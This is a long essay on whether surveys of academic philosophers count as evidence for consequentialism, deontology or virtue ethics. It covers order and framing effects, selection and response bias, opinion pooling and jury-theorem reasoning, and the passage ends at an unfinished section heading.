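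Changing your answer because of an earlier case isn't always a mistake. Thinking about the man on the footbridge might make you notice something about the man on the side track that you would have missed. *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism* argues that any plausible version of the argument that order effects show intuitions to be unreliable leads to an untenable conclusion. Learning from earlier cases could explain some of the changes in verdicts, but it can't so easily explain the 2012 result about double effect, because the philosophers had all seen the same cases by the time they answered that question.

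### Wording and point of view

The second study also used a well-known puzzle about risk. A disease will kill 800 people unless you choose one of two programmes. One will certainly save 200, and the other has a one in four chance of saving all 800 and otherwise saves nobody. Some participants read how many people would be saved under each programme, and others read how many would die. The options are the same, but people usually prefer the certain programme in the first wording and the gamble in the second, and so did the philosophers.

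Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013), in *Moral intuitions*, instead varied who was acting. In one of their cases, a captain is about to shoot twenty villagers and offers to let nineteen go if a visitor shoots one. For some participants the visitor was "you", and for others he was "Jim". Tobia and colleagues gave this case to 62 philosophers at a conference and 40 undergraduates. They gave a trolley case to another 49 philosophers, whom they compared with undergraduates from an earlier experiment by Nadelhoffer and Feltz.

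| Answer | Wordings compared | Philosophers (%) | Comparison group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the gamble | "saved" / "die" | 32 / 79 | 43 / 83, other academics |
| The visitor must shoot one villager | "Jim" / "you" | 9 / 36 | 53 / 19, undergraduates |
| The bystander may switch the trolley | "John" / "you" | 64 / 89 | 90 / 65, undergraduates |

Philosophers found killing one person less acceptable for Jim and John than for themselves, while the undergraduates did the opposite. Tobia and colleagues can't think of a good reason why the same act would be obligatory for you and not for Jim. But these samples are small. If half of the 62 philosophers read each version of the villagers case, about eight people account for the whole difference. FORRT's *The Actor–Observer Bias and Moral Intuitions*, a page in a database of replications, also records that a 2018 attempt to repeat Nadelhoffer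 and Feltz's experiment failed.

Horvath and Wiegmann (2021), in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, looked for the same effect in a large online study and concluded that it probably doesn't exist in either group. They also tested four other ways of influencing answers. One was to change how a question described the outcome of an action. In the test case, Carl can make a noise that will draw a shark away from five swimmers and towards a fisherman. Participants rated whether he should make the noise, and the question said this "will result in" either the five being saved or the fisherman being killed. The choice of wording made a significant difference to laypeople's ratings but not to moral philosophers' ratings.

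That may be a real advantage for the philosophers, but the evidence is weak. Wiegmann acknowledged in the discussion of the post that the shark result wouldn't be significant after a correction for testing several effects, though he would bet on it replicating. The wording still significantly affected the philosophers' answers to a version of the disease puzzle. Across all five cases, it influenced them slightly less than it influenced laypeople, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Horvath and Wiegmann point out that nobody could have predicted without an experiment which cases philosophers would handle better.

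The disease puzzle also produces an unusually large wording effect. McDonald (2021) pooled 146 experiments, with nearly 50,000 participants, on how positive and negative wording affects moral judgements. The average effect was half a standard deviation, which fell to 0.22 after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. Rewording an ordinary survey question may therefore not move philosophers by 47 points, as it did in the disease puzzle.

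Even so, the disease puzzle shows that a majority can be misleading. If Schwitzgebel and Cushman had used only the "die" wording, they would have found that 79% of philosophers favoured the gamble. Averaged over the two wordings, philosophers chose it about 56% of the time and other academics about 63%. If the gamble is the right choice, the other academics were therefore more accurate. If the certain programme is right, philosophers were more accurate, by about 44% to 37%. We can't say which group judged better without knowing the right answer, and there may not be one, since both programmes save 200 people on average.

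### Quick verdicts and considered ones

Before researchers had tested philosophers, the usual reply to experiments of this kind, known as the expertise defence, was that they tested the wrong people. Rini's *Analogies, moral intuitions, and the expertise defence* quotes Timothy Williamson's 2011 version. Williamson argued that physicists don't have to stop work and study their own skill at experiments when untrained undergraduates do them badly, and that the same goes for philosophers when undergraduates are bad at thought experiments. He put the burden of proof on the critics, and the experiments with philosophers go some way towards meeting it.

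Jesper Ryberg argues against comparing philosophers with other experts. A beginner at chess has no strong feeling about a difficult position, he says, but people with no philosophical training react strongly and immediately to moral cases, so those reactions don't seem to depend on training. Rini replies that untrained people also have confident opinions about physics, medicine and law, where experts clearly exist. A patient may be sure of his own diagnosis and still be much worse at diagnosis than his doctor.

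Ryberg's other objection, that philosophers lack feedback on whether their moral judgments are correct, is harder to answer. A chess player finds out whether her move was good, a mathematician can check a proof, and a doctor can see whether a patient gets better. A philosopher who rejects a theory because it has a counterintuitive implication doesn't later discover whether she was right. Without such feedback, years of practice might make her more confident without making her judgments more accurate. Her colleagues' objections can expose a bad argument, but they can't show that a moral starting point is false if she and her colleagues all share it.

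In *How not to test for philosophical expertise*, Rini makes a more promising defence by distinguishing having better intuitions from making better use of them. Philosophers might have the same unreliable first reactions as everyone else but be better at noticing which ones to discard. John Rawls, whose work shaped how many philosophers build moral theories, wanted them to rely only on "considered judgments", which people hold confidently and which stay the same over time. A rating that changes with the order in which two cases are presented wouldn't qualify. Rini also objects that philosophers already know the trolley problem, so answering a question about it is a different task for them than for someone who has never seen it.

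Schwitzgebel and Cushman's second study partly answers this, since philosophers who said they had stable opinions were no less affected. Either they were wrong about the stability, or a number on a seven-point scale doesn't capture the opinion they had in mind. But no experiment has followed a philosopher through the years in which she tries out a theory, hears objections to it and revises it, and a minute and a half of reflection isn't a good substitute for that process.

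Some evidence suggests that philosophers have the skills this longer process needs. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite research in which philosophers did unusually well on arithmetic problems that tempt people into a quick wrong answer, and philosophy graduate students evaluated arguments and evidence much better than groups such as schoolteachers. Daily Nous' *Philosophers, Concepts, and Cognitive Biases* describes a study by Fischer, Engelhardt and Herbelot in which philosophers were better than psychology undergraduates at using conceptual information. These results support what Singer says about arguments and concepts, but they may only show that people who are good at such tasks become philosophers.

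### How ethicists behave

If ethicists understood morality better than other people, you might expect them to behave better. Schmittat and Burgmer (2020), in *Lay Beliefs in Moral Expertise*, found that laypeople associate moral experts with a virtuous character. But Tobia and colleagues cite research by Schwitzgebel that suggests ethicists behave no more ethically than others. They also cite a survey by Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust in which philosophers didn't think ethicists behaved substantially better than other philosophers. Researchers who later repeated some of this work also found that ethicists behaved no better than other academics on the vast majority of issues. The exception was vegetarianism, on which ethicists had stricter views and also reported acting on them more.

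Studies of how ethicists behave are weak evidence about how well they judge moral questions, because people may not act on what they know. A doctor who smokes may know exactly what smoking does to her lungs. The philosopher Alastair Norcross, commenting on Horvath and Wiegmann's study, said he could think of many situations in which he almost certainly wouldn't do what morality recommends. Rini leaves the conduct studies aside partly because they depend on an assumption about how moral knowledge affects behaviour.

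Studies of ethicists' conduct also need a standard of good behaviour. Ethicists who eat less meat behave better only if eating meat is wrong, and about half the philosophers in the 2020 PhilPapers survey think it is permissible. Conduct would be more informative if, as Hills thinks, a virtuous person is an authority on what is right. But then it would make more sense to look for virtuous people directly, and the research provides no evidence that ethicists are more likely to be virtuous.

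### What this means for the choice among theories

Participants in these experiments didn't have to choose between consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics. The closest thing to a moral theory in the experiments was the doctrine of double effect, and the evidence is mixed on whether the order of cases affects philosophers' belief in it. The small net shifts among people who answered both PhilPapers surveys don't suggest that philosophers' theories are as easy to influence as their verdicts on trolley cases.

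Random order effects would also have a limited effect on a survey's results. The 2009 PhilPapers survey gave respondents its questions in random order, so no single order could have pushed all of them towards the same theory. A bias shared by the whole profession would be worse, because it wouldn't average out. Commenting on Schwitzgebel's post, the philosopher Mike Otsuka suggested that philosophers accept diverting the trolley in some complicated cases partly because they first met those cases alongside the ordinary trolley problem. When he showed his students a footbridge-style case first, most of those who gave an opinion thought it was wrong to divert the trolley in one of the complicated cases. Schwitzgebel replied that he and Cushman had looked at published papers in a preliminary way and seen no strong link between the order of the cases and the paper's conclusion.

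Schwitzgebel also recalled, with some hesitation, that ethicists who favoured consequentialism tended to show larger order effects than those who favoured deontology or virtue ethics. This is not evidence against consequentialism. A consequentialist's theory implies that she should push the man, but her immediate reaction may be that she mustn't. A deontologist usually has no such conflict, so she can give steady answers whether or not her theory is true.

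The results matter more for deciding which philosophers to listen to. Nora, the consequentialist from the earlier example, lowered her credence because ethics specialists favoured deontology. In these experiments, specialists weren't steadier judges than other philosophers, so steadiness isn't a reason for her to prefer their answers to those of the whole profession, which is almost evenly divided between the two theories. She could still prefer the specialists because they know the arguments better, but she has less reason to think that their reactions to cases are better than anybody else's.

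Cholbi (2018), in *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory*, argues that moral expertise consists at least partly in knowing the correct or best moral theory. If he is right, and only one of the three theories is correct, then supporters of the other two lack part of what makes somebody a moral expert. You would have to know which theory is correct before you could tell which philosophers to trust, and then you would no longer need their judgment. A survey can help only if philosophers are reliable in some way that you can recognise without first choosing a theory.

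### Testing expertise without the right answers

Experiments on order and wording can reveal some errors, but they would not detect someone who always gives the same wrong answer. Researchers could test more of Singer's claim than they have.

Researchers could write one argument for consequentialism and one for deontology, both containing the same indisputable logical mistake, and ask philosophers and other educated people to assess them. If philosophers found the mistake more often than other people did, and as often in the argument for their own theory as in the argument for the rival theory, they would have shown both skill and fairness. If they found it mainly in the argument for the rival theory, their support for their own theory should count for less.

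A slower experiment would test considered views. Universities could randomly assign new graduate students to study the theories and the standard cases in different orders, and researchers could ask them several years later which theory they accepted. If the groups still differed, part of the split in the profession would probably be due to accidents of teaching. If the groups started far apart but converged, that would be some evidence that long study corrects early bias, though students in the same department might also converge because they influence one another.

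Neither experiment would produce a figure like the 90% reliability the foundation head assumed in the earlier example. To estimate reliability, researchers would need questions with known answers. The closest substitute is probably a set of questions that people once disputed and now almost all answer the same way, such as whether slavery is wrong. Researchers could compare what philosophers wrote about them at the time with what other educated people wrote. They would have to choose the questions before looking up the philosophers' answers, since it is easy to pick questions that make philosophers look good or bad. They would also have to assume that today's consensus is correct. And even if philosophers judged slavery better than others did, they might not be better at choosing between consequentialism and deontology, because people can agree that slavery is wrong without agreeing on why.

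## Who becomes a philosopher and who answers the survey

Even if philosophers judge moral questions well, the survey percentages depend on who becomes a philosopher and who answers. Someone appears in the PhilPapers figures only if she takes up philosophy, stays long enough to get a job, receives an invitation and completes the questionnaire. If supporters of one moral theory are more likely to get through any of these stages, this selection effect will raise the theory's share even if nobody has found a better argument for it.

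### Belief before entry

The clearest sign of selection is in the philosophy of religion, where 78% of the specialists who took a side in 2020 were theists, compared with 22% of all philosophers who did. Either the arguments that specialists study persuade them, or people who already believe in God are more likely to choose the subject.

Choice of specialism alone could produce the whole gap. The percentages imply that roughly 126 specialists took a side, of whom about 98 were theists. Those 98 are 29% of the theists in the survey, while the other 28 are only about 2% of the atheists. So if nobody changed their mind about God, theists would have to be about twelve times as likely as atheists to specialise in the philosophy of religion. That is quite believable, because theists have an obvious reason to spend a career on questions about God and most atheists probably find other subjects more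 rewarding.

Many philosophers' belief in God also seems to have a source outside academic philosophy. Yaden and Anderson (2021), in *The psychology of philosophy*, asked 314 philosophers whether they had had a profound religious experience that changed the direction of their life. The answers correlated with theism at 0.63, one of the strongest links in the study. The question didn't cover when the experience happened, but academic philosophy probably didn't cause it.

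A much weaker preference would explain why ethicists favour deontology more than other philosophers do. If nobody changed their mind, people who favour deontology would only have to be about one and a half times as likely as everyone else to go into ethics. We can't tell from the survey whether the arguments made these ethicists deontologists.

### Traits that go with a moral theory

People who take up philosophy may also differ from others in temperament or experience. Yaden and Anderson gave participants the thirty questions from the 2009 PhilPapers survey, along with questionnaires about personality, wellbeing, life experiences and interest in numbers (for example, how helpful they find tables and graphs in newspaper stories).

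Interest in numbers correlated with consequentialism at 0.22 and with virtue ethics at −0.25. Religious experience correlated with consequentialism at −0.21 and with virtue ethics at 0.22. So if philosophy attracts people who like numbers and puts off religious people, both tendencies would raise the share of consequentialists and lower the share of virtue ethicists.

These correlations are modest. If you divided philosophers into two halves by their interest in numbers, a correlation of 0.22 would mean that roughly 35% of the more interested half were consequentialists, and 16% of the less interested half. If the profession recruited three quarters of its members from the more interested group, consequentialism's share would rise from about 26% to 31%. Even this small rise assumes that people are interested in numbers before they become consequentialists. Somebody might instead start caring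 about statistics because she has become a consequentialist and wants to know which charities save the most lives.

Yaden and Anderson found no significant link between any personality trait and any philosophical view after correcting for the large number of comparisons. But they measured each trait with only two questions, and they acknowledge that such a strict correction can hide real effects.

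Skill at reasoning doesn't seem to favour consequentialism over deontology. *Great Minds Do Not Think Alike* (Byrd 2022) reports two studies with 1,299 participants in total, roughly 600 of whom had a philosophy PhD or were working towards one. Participants answered puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. For example, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, how much does the ball cost? Many people say 10 cents, but the answer is 5.

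On the larger set of puzzles in the second study, people who got more right were more likely to be atheists (a correlation of 0.35) and to turn the trolley (0.19). The correlation with choosing between consequentialism and deontology was 0.00. Byrd's sample mixed philosophers with laypeople, which could hide a pattern among philosophers alone. But Yaden and Anderson, who gave philosophers a shorter version of the test, also found no significant link between scores and consequentialism. Neither result is much evidence about virtue ethics, which Byrd didn't offer as an option.

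### Politics and hiring

Departments may also prefer to hire people who share their outlook. For *Ideological diversity, hostility, and discrimination in philosophy*, Peters, Honeycutt and colleagues (2020) surveyed 794 people on an international philosophy mailing list, including many graduate students. Of these, 75% leaned left, 14% leaned right and 11% were moderates.

Participants across the political spectrum reported hostility towards their views. About half thought it was unjustified to discriminate against left- or right-leaning colleagues, but a significant minority said they were willing to discriminate against people with the opposite politics. Heterodox Academy, which campaigns for a wider range of viewpoints in universities, points out that the further left participants were, the more justified they thought it was to discriminate against the right, whereas almost nobody on the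 right thought it was justified to discriminate against the left.

*Reasons for Concern* (2019), an earlier draft of the same paper, describes a 2011 survey by George Yancey that asked about hiring directly. Yancey asked 160 American philosophers how an applicant's political party would affect their willingness to accept her, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 is neutral. The average was 4.2 for Democrats and 3.7 for Republicans. Even slight preferences like these can decide who gets a job when many good candidates apply. Peters and colleagues don't claim that bias is the main reason there are so few conservatives in philosophy, since conservatives may be less inclined to enter it.

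It is less clear that any of this affects the split among moral theories. In Yaden and Anderson's sample, right-leaning philosophers were more likely to be theists and political libertarians, but none of the three moral theories was significantly correlated with political leaning. The weakest correlations that survived their correction were about 0.19, so the study could have missed a smaller one. The hiring studies covered politics but not moral theory, so they don't show whether a department full of consequentialists prefers to hire another consequentialist.

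Selection may matter more for the practical questions on which philosophers mostly agree. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, the view that abortion is permissible had a correlation of −0.65 with theism, far stronger than any link between a moral theory and the traits above. If philosophers were as likely as other people to believe in God, the 82% majority on abortion would probably be much smaller. The majority may still be right, but agreement among philosophers isn't necessarily better evidence than a three-way split, because it may partly reflect a belief about God that most of them held before they studied any ethics.

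Women are scarce in philosophy and made up just over 20% of the 2020 respondents who gave their gender. They were slightly less likely than men to say one should switch the trolley (correlation −0.13). But no moral theory appears among the survey's strongest correlations with gender, so hiring more women probably wouldn't change the split between moral theories much.

### Whom the surveys contacted

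The surveys left out most philosophers who don't work in English. Thomistica, a website about Thomas Aquinas, quotes Bourget and Chalmers' warning that the 2009 target group had a strong bias towards analytic or English-speaking philosophy. The 2020 survey reached further, but according to PhilPeople's *Target Population*, 6,112 of the 7,685 people on its list worked in six mainly English-speaking countries, and a philosopher in Beijing who published only in Chinese could not be included.

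Fifty-six percent of respondents worked in the US. Twelve worked in Brazil, six in South Africa and five in Mexico. Countries the results don't name, such as India and Japan, had at most five each. Philosophers in the US were less likely than others to favour consequentialism (correlation −0.13), which corresponds to about 25% support in the US and 37% elsewhere. If only a third of respondents had worked in the US, consequentialism's inclusive share would have been about 33% instead of 31%. That is a small change, but most of the respondents outside the US worked in Britain, Canada, Australia and Europe.

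About 80% of the 2020 respondents described themselves as analytic philosophers and 6% as continental philosophers, whose tradition draws mainly on French and German thinkers. On the mailing list that Peters and colleagues used, 28% worked in continental philosophy. Yaden and Anderson found that analytic philosophers were more likely than others to switch the trolley (0.23) but found no significant difference on moral theory.

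It is harder to guess what philosophers outside these traditions would say. Confucian ethics is largely about good character, so including more Confucian philosophers might raise the share who favor virtue ethics. But some of them might reject all three labels, since Bourget and Chalmers drew their questions from the analytic, English-language tradition. They say they couldn't find suitable questions from non-Western traditions that enough respondents would know, and that in retrospect they could have done more.

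Even within English-speaking countries, a survey's results depend on which departments it contacts. The wider 2020 group had more theists and more virtue ethicists than the highly ranked departments. Given the link between virtue ethics and religious experience, the difference in religion may help explain the difference in support for virtue ethics.

### Who replied

Most people invited to take the 2020 survey didn't complete it. To find out how they differed from those who did, Bourget and Chalmers used their database of philosophers, which recorded workplaces for nearly all of those invited. They estimated people's specialisms from their publications and their gender from their first names, then divided each group's share of the respondents by its share of the people invited.

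| Group | Share of respondents divided by share of those invited |
|---|---|
| Metaphysics and epistemology | 1.54 |
| Ethics and other value theory | 0.89 |
| History of philosophy | 0.73 |
| Traditions such as Asian and continental philosophy | 0.51 |
| Men | 1.12 |
| Women | 0.77 |

They corrected for these differences by giving more weight to people from groups that replied less often. If they had adjusted only for specialism, each historian would have counted as about 1.4 respondents and each specialist in metaphysics or epistemology as about 0.65. Correcting for both specialism and gender barely changed the shares for the moral theories. They didn't correct for region, because views depended only weakly on it and they had too few respondents to divide further.

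But reweighting can't correct for differences in who responds within a group. If consequentialist historians are more willing to answer surveys than other historians, counting every historian 1.4 times leaves the error in place. Bourget and Chalmers accept that such biases are likely and that they can't measure them.

You can still work out how much a hidden bias might matter. If 32% of consequentialists replied and 21% of everyone else did, consequentialists would be about 15% of the people invited, although they made up 21% of respondents. If consequentialists were less likely to reply by the same ratio, the true figure would be about 29%. Gaps this large are realistic, since specialists in metaphysics and epistemology were about twice as likely to reply as historians of philosophy.

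An error this large could easily mislead anyone who follows the most popular theory. But someone who maximises expected choiceworthiness would still keep her promise instead of driving the stranger, because even at 29% consequentialism would have only about 1.6 times deontology's share, not the two and a half times needed to change her decision.

Yaden and Anderson's sample suggests that the worry is real. They emailed 3,683 people, mostly in highly ranked departments, and publicised the survey on a blog and on social media. They got 314 usable responses, so at most 9% of the people they emailed are in the sample. When asked the 2009 survey's question on moral theory, 28% chose virtue ethics, 26% consequentialism and 22% deontology, the reverse of the 2009 order. Chance alone is unlikely to explain virtue ethics' rise of nearly ten points. The two samples also differ in other ways, including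 the year and the presence of some graduate students, so it isn't clear how much of the difference comes from who chose to reply.

### Shared training

Even if every philosopher answered a survey, many of the answers would still have a common source. Kelly argues that philosophers' opinions aren't independent, using a story G. A. Cohen tells partly about himself. Cohen could have gone to Harvard for graduate study but chose Oxford, where he came to accept the analytic-synthetic distinction. He believed he would have rejected it if he had gone to Harvard. He still found the arguments for it convincing, but he was troubled that his belief seemed to depend on where he had studied, because studying at Oxford is no evidence that the distinction is real.

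A consequentialist could tell a similar story if a brilliant teacher won her over in a graduate seminar. If 30 of that teacher's students answer the survey, their agreement is much weaker evidence than 30 independent judgements would be.

Shared training can make the ranking of theories depend on a few hiring decisions, even though it doesn't favour any particular theory. In the 2020 survey, 373 people chose only consequentialism and 343 chose only deontology. If one large graduate programme had hired a different ethicist decades ago, sixteen of those consequentialists might have become deontologists, which would have put deontology ahead.

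None of the survey's strongest correlations links moral theory to the region where respondents took their PhD. But differences between departments could cancel out within a region, for example if one American department produced mostly consequentialists and another mostly deontologists. The 2020 survey asked respondents which university granted their doctorate, so researchers could check whether people from the same department agree more often than they would by chance. They would also have to allow for students who choose a department because they already hold the views common there.

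### When selection improves a group

Selection can also make a group's opinions more reliable. Medical schools fail students who keep misreading scans, which benefits patients. If careless reasoners tend to leave philosophy, the people who remain should be better judges of moral theories than the people who started.

Suppose 60 of 100 careful students and 50 of 100 careless students accept the true moral theory, or 55% of the students overall. If 80 of the careful students and 20 of the careless ones become philosophers, and within each group the theory a student accepts doesn't affect who does, then selection raises the expected share who accept the true theory from 55% of the students to 58% of the philosophers.

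But the share would also rise from 55% to 58% if departments ignored careful reasoning and preferred that theory, keeping 53% of its supporters and 47% of everyone else. They could just as easily have preferred a false theory. The percentages would change in the same way, so you can't tell from a survey of the people who stayed whether selection brought the profession closer to the truth.

Philosophers do better than other people on reasoning puzzles, and Byrd found that those who had studied philosophy for longer did better still. Philosophy may teach people to reason carefully, careless students may leave, or both. But puzzle scores were unrelated to whether philosophers favoured consequentialism or deontology, so there is no sign that keeping the better reasoners has moved the profession towards either theory. Skill at judging moral arguments may differ from skill at short puzzles, however,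 and could still lead philosophers towards one of the theories.

To separate these explanations, researchers would have to record people's views before graduate study. They could ask new students which moral theory they favour and how confident they are, test how well they assess arguments, and question them again ten years later, including those who had left philosophy. If supporters of one theory left more often than equally skilled supporters of another, that would suggest bias or discouragement. If skill predicted who stayed and theory made no further difference, selection would probably have improved the group. If the split between theories changed mainly because those who stayed changed their minds, researchers would have to find out whether arguments had persuaded them or they had drifted towards their teachers' views.

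The same method would work for the philosophy of religion. If nearly all the theist specialists had believed in God before they began studying the subject, and as many specialists had stopped believing as had started, the fact that 78% of specialists are theists would be very weak evidence about the arguments.

Part of the data for a study like this may already exist. *On the Results of the PhilPapers Surveys* reports that 829 graduate students and 217 undergraduates also took the 2009 survey. Some have probably become philosophers since, and researchers could ask the students the same question again. The students volunteered, so they may not be typical, and researchers would have to track down those who left philosophy.

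## How a split among philosophers converts into credences

Even if every philosopher answered a survey, their votes wouldn't show how confident they were. Suppose each philosopher chose one theory and the shares were 37% for virtue ethics, 32% for deontology and 31% for consequentialism, close to the 2020 inclusive shares. If everyone were certain of their chosen theory, those shares would also be the profession's average credences. But if each philosopher had a credence of 0.6 in their chosen theory and 0.2 in each of the others, the average credences would be about 0.35 in virtue ethics (0.37 × 0.6 + 0.63 × 0.2), 0.33 in deontology and 0.32 in consequentialism.

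If some camps are more confident than others, average credence can rank the theories in a different order from the votes. Suppose virtue ethicists have credences of 0.40 in their own theory, 0.35 in deontology and 0.25 in consequentialism. Deontologists give their own theory 0.6 and each rival 0.2, and consequentialists give theirs 0.8 and each rival 0.1. The average credence is then 0.40 in consequentialism, 0.35 in deontology and 0.24 in virtue ethics, which reverses the order of the votes.

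The 2009 PhilPapers survey gives some indication of respondents' confidence because it recorded whether they accepted a theory or only leaned towards it. About 40% of those who chose deontology or consequentialism accepted it, compared with 31% of those who chose virtue ethics. If we guess that accepting a theory means a credence of 0.8 and leaning means 0.5, with the remainder split evenly between the other two theories, the average credences among everyone who chose a single theory are 0.36 for deontology, 0.35 for consequentialism and 0.30 for virtue ethics. The rescaled shares were 0.38, 0.35 and 0.27.

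### Two ways to average credences

If you did know every philosopher's credences, you would still need a formula for combining them, which is known as opinion pooling. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, compare the main candidates. Linear pooling takes a weighted average, so the pooled credence in a theory *T* is

*P*(*T*) = *w*₁*P*₁(*T*) + *w*₂*P*₂(*T*) + … + *w*ₙ*P*ₙ(*T*),

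where *P*₁(*T*) is the first person's credence in *T*, *w*₁ is the weight you give that person, and the weights add up to 1. Geometric pooling multiplies the credences and takes a root. With equal weights, the formula is

*P*(*T*) = *c* × [*P*₁(*T*) × *P*₂(*T*) × … × *P*ₙ(*T*)]^(1/*n*),

where *c* is whatever number makes the pooled credences in all the theories add up to 1.

In the example where everyone gives 0.6 to a favourite theory, both formulas produce 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32. But they can give different results when new evidence arrives. Suppose one philosopher has a credence of 0.9 in consequentialism and another has 0.3, and both give the rest to deontology. They then agree that a new argument is four times as likely to have turned up if deontology is true as if consequentialism is. If you average their credences first, you get 0.6, which the argument lowers to 0.27. If they update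 first, they reach 0.69 and 0.10, which average 0.39. So the linear pool depends on whether you survey philosophers before or after they hear the argument, while the geometric pool is 0.33 either way.

Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, list this as one of several faults of linear averaging. Another is that your final credence can depend on the order in which you meet people. If you start with a credence of 0.3 and average with someone at 0.5 and then with someone at 0.8, you end at 0.6. If you meet them in the opposite order, you end at 0.525.

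Linear pooling has its own advantage, because the pooled credence in a theory depends only on people's credences in that theory. Suppose one philosopher has 0.8 in consequentialism and 0.2 in deontology, and another has the reverse. Both formulas give each theory 0.5. Now divide consequentialism into two versions. The first philosopher gives them 0.78 and 0.02, and the second gives them 0.02 and 0.18. Linear pooling still gives deontology 0.5, but geometric pooling raises it to 0.68, because the two philosophers disagree about which version of consequentialism is right. The result of geometric pooling therefore depends partly on how finely the questionnaire divides the theories. Under geometric pooling, a single respondent who is certain that a theory is false would also reduce its pooled credence to zero.

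Dietrich and List think linear pooling can be justified as a fair procedure but not as a way of finding the truth. They favour geometric pooling when people have the same information but interpret it differently. When people have separate information, they would multiply the credences without taking a root. If several climate experts each reach 0.9 from different evidence, their combined evidence supports more than 0.9, but an average can't exceed the highest credence averaged. Easwaran and colleagues also defend a multiplying rule, using Christensen's case of two doctors who independently check a dose. One is 97% confident in the dose and the other 96%, and the rule makes both 99.8% confident.

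Philosophers seem to fall between these cases. They have mostly read the same arguments, but each also has her own reactions to particular cases.

### Votes as evidence

You can also skip the philosophers' credences and ask how likely their votes would be if each theory were true. Suppose each respondent independently has a 0.40 chance of picking the true theory and a 0.30 chance of picking each false one. Every vote for a theory then makes it 0.40/0.30, or 4/3, times as likely compared with a rival, and every vote for the rival cancels one of those. If one theory leads another by 50 votes, the survey favours it by

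(4/3)^50, or about 1.8 million to 1.

Someone who started with a credence of 0.01 in the leading theory and 0.99 in its rival would end up almost certain of the leading theory.

This is closely related to Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, the mathematics behind the earlier case of the 99 peers. In *Bridging Dependence*, Karge (2026) states the theorem for two options and voters who are equally reliable, more likely to be right than wrong, and independent of one another. Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the number of voters grows, even if each voter is barely better than chance.

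Under these assumptions, only the size of the lead matters. Easwaran and colleagues give the example of jurors who are each right 80% of the time. If the jurors really are independent, a 10–0 vote favours its verdict by 4^10, or about a million to 1, and so does a vote of 1,010 to 1,000, though most people would trust the unanimous jury more.

The calculation gives opposite results for the 2009 and 2020 PhilPapers surveys. In 2009, deontology led consequentialism by 21 votes, which would favour deontology by about 420 to 1. In 2020, consequentialism led by 30 votes among people who chose only one theory, which would favour consequentialism by about 5,600 to 1. The 2020 survey reached a wider group, but that doesn't justify moving from near certainty of one theory to near certainty of the other.

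The votes also fit the assumptions badly. With 1,500 independent respondents, you would expect about 600 votes for the true theory and 450 for each of the others. The true theory would lead a given rival by 50 votes or fewer only about once in a thousand such surveys. A close result therefore suggests that philosophers are less reliable than the model assumes, that they aren't independent, or both.

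Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, see a tension between assuming that voters are independent and assuming that they are competent. Suppose a famous argument for deontology contains a mistake that almost nobody has noticed. If you don't know about the mistake, you can't treat philosophers' errors as independent, because the argument may have misled many of them at once. Knowing about it lets you account for some of the dependence, but then you can no longer assume that each philosopher is more likely to pick the true theory.

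### Correcting for dependence

Shared teachers, textbooks and traditions mean that 1,500 answers are worth fewer than 1,500 independent ones. Statisticians have a standard correction for this. Let *r* be the average correlation between two respondents' answers, given which theory is true. It is 0 if they answer independently and 1 if they always agree. Correlation makes a theory's share vary more from one possible survey to another. Compared with *n* independent respondents, it multiplies the variance of the share by 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*. The effective number of respondents is the number of independent people whose share would vary by the same amount:

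effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, credit this correction to the statistician Leslie Kish and use it to estimate how many independent answers a team of AI models effectively gives. The effective number can't exceed 1/*r*, however large *n* gets.

With 1,500 respondents and *r* = 0.1, the effective number is about 10. Shrinking the 50-vote lead in the same proportion leaves 0.33 of a vote, which lowers the odds to (4/3)^0.33, or about 1.1 to 1. Asking another 13,500 philosophers with the same correlation would barely raise the effective number.

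| Assumed correlation | Effective respondents | Effective lead | Odds for the leader over the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,500 | 50 | 1.8 million to 1 |
| 0.001 | 600 | 20 | 316 to 1 |
| 0.01 | 94 | 3.1 | 2.5 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.33 | 1.1 to 1 |

Shrinking the lead like this is an approximation, because the formula matches how much a share of the votes would vary, and that doesn't determine how likely a particular set of votes is if a given theory is true. It treats each vote as a small fraction of an independent one. Easwaran and colleagues suggest something similar. If five partly dependent people are together worth three independent ones, they give each person a weight of 3/5. They leave open whether any simple formula handles such cases properly.

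The approximation is close to the result of a fuller model in this case. In that model, shared influences first set the probability that philosophers pick each theory, and each philosopher then chooses separately. The average probability is still 0.40 for the true theory and 0.30 for each false one, but the influences vary enough to produce a correlation of 0.1 between philosophers' choices. If the probabilities follow a Dirichlet distribution, a standard choice for sets of shares, then 530 votes against 480 favour the leader by about (530/480)^0.9, or 1.09 to 1.

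The bigger problem is that *r* is assumed, not measured. If philosophers belonged to 30 schools of thought with 50 members each, with a correlation of 0.3 between members of the same school and none between members of different schools, the average over all pairs would be only about 0.01. That would leave odds of 2.5 to 1. An average of 0.1 would probably require influences that extend across most of the profession.

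Karge's model has one such influence, an opinion leader whom each voter follows with some fixed probability. When the leader is as reliable as the voters, the correlation is that probability squared, so *r* = 0.1 means each philosopher has about a 32% chance of following the leader. But the leader's theory would then get more than half the votes, which no theory got in the surveys. So if *r* is as high as 0.1, several influences must be pulling philosophers in different directions. Even a much weaker leader would undermine the jury theorem, because with a margin of 0.10 between the true theory and each false one, Karge's guarantee that a large enough group will get the right answer requires a correlation below about 0.008.

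Researchers could learn something about local influences from agreement within departments, but an influence on the whole profession is harder to detect. If every philosopher grew up with the same misleading intuition, a single survey would show the same split as if they had independently found the intuition convincing.

You could instead use a decision rule that is safe whatever the correlation is. De Oliveira, Ishii and Lin (2023), in *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information*, study someone who knows how good each source is but not how the sources are related. If she wants the best result she can guarantee under the worst possible correlation, and there are two possible states of the world and two actions, she can do no better than to use one source and ignore the rest. Choosing between driving the stranger and keeping your promise has this form if you leave virtue ethics aside. On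 this rule, the other 1,499 philosophers wouldn't affect your choice. The rule is extremely cautious, since the worst possible correlation may be very unlikely.

### Why pooling and updating give different answers

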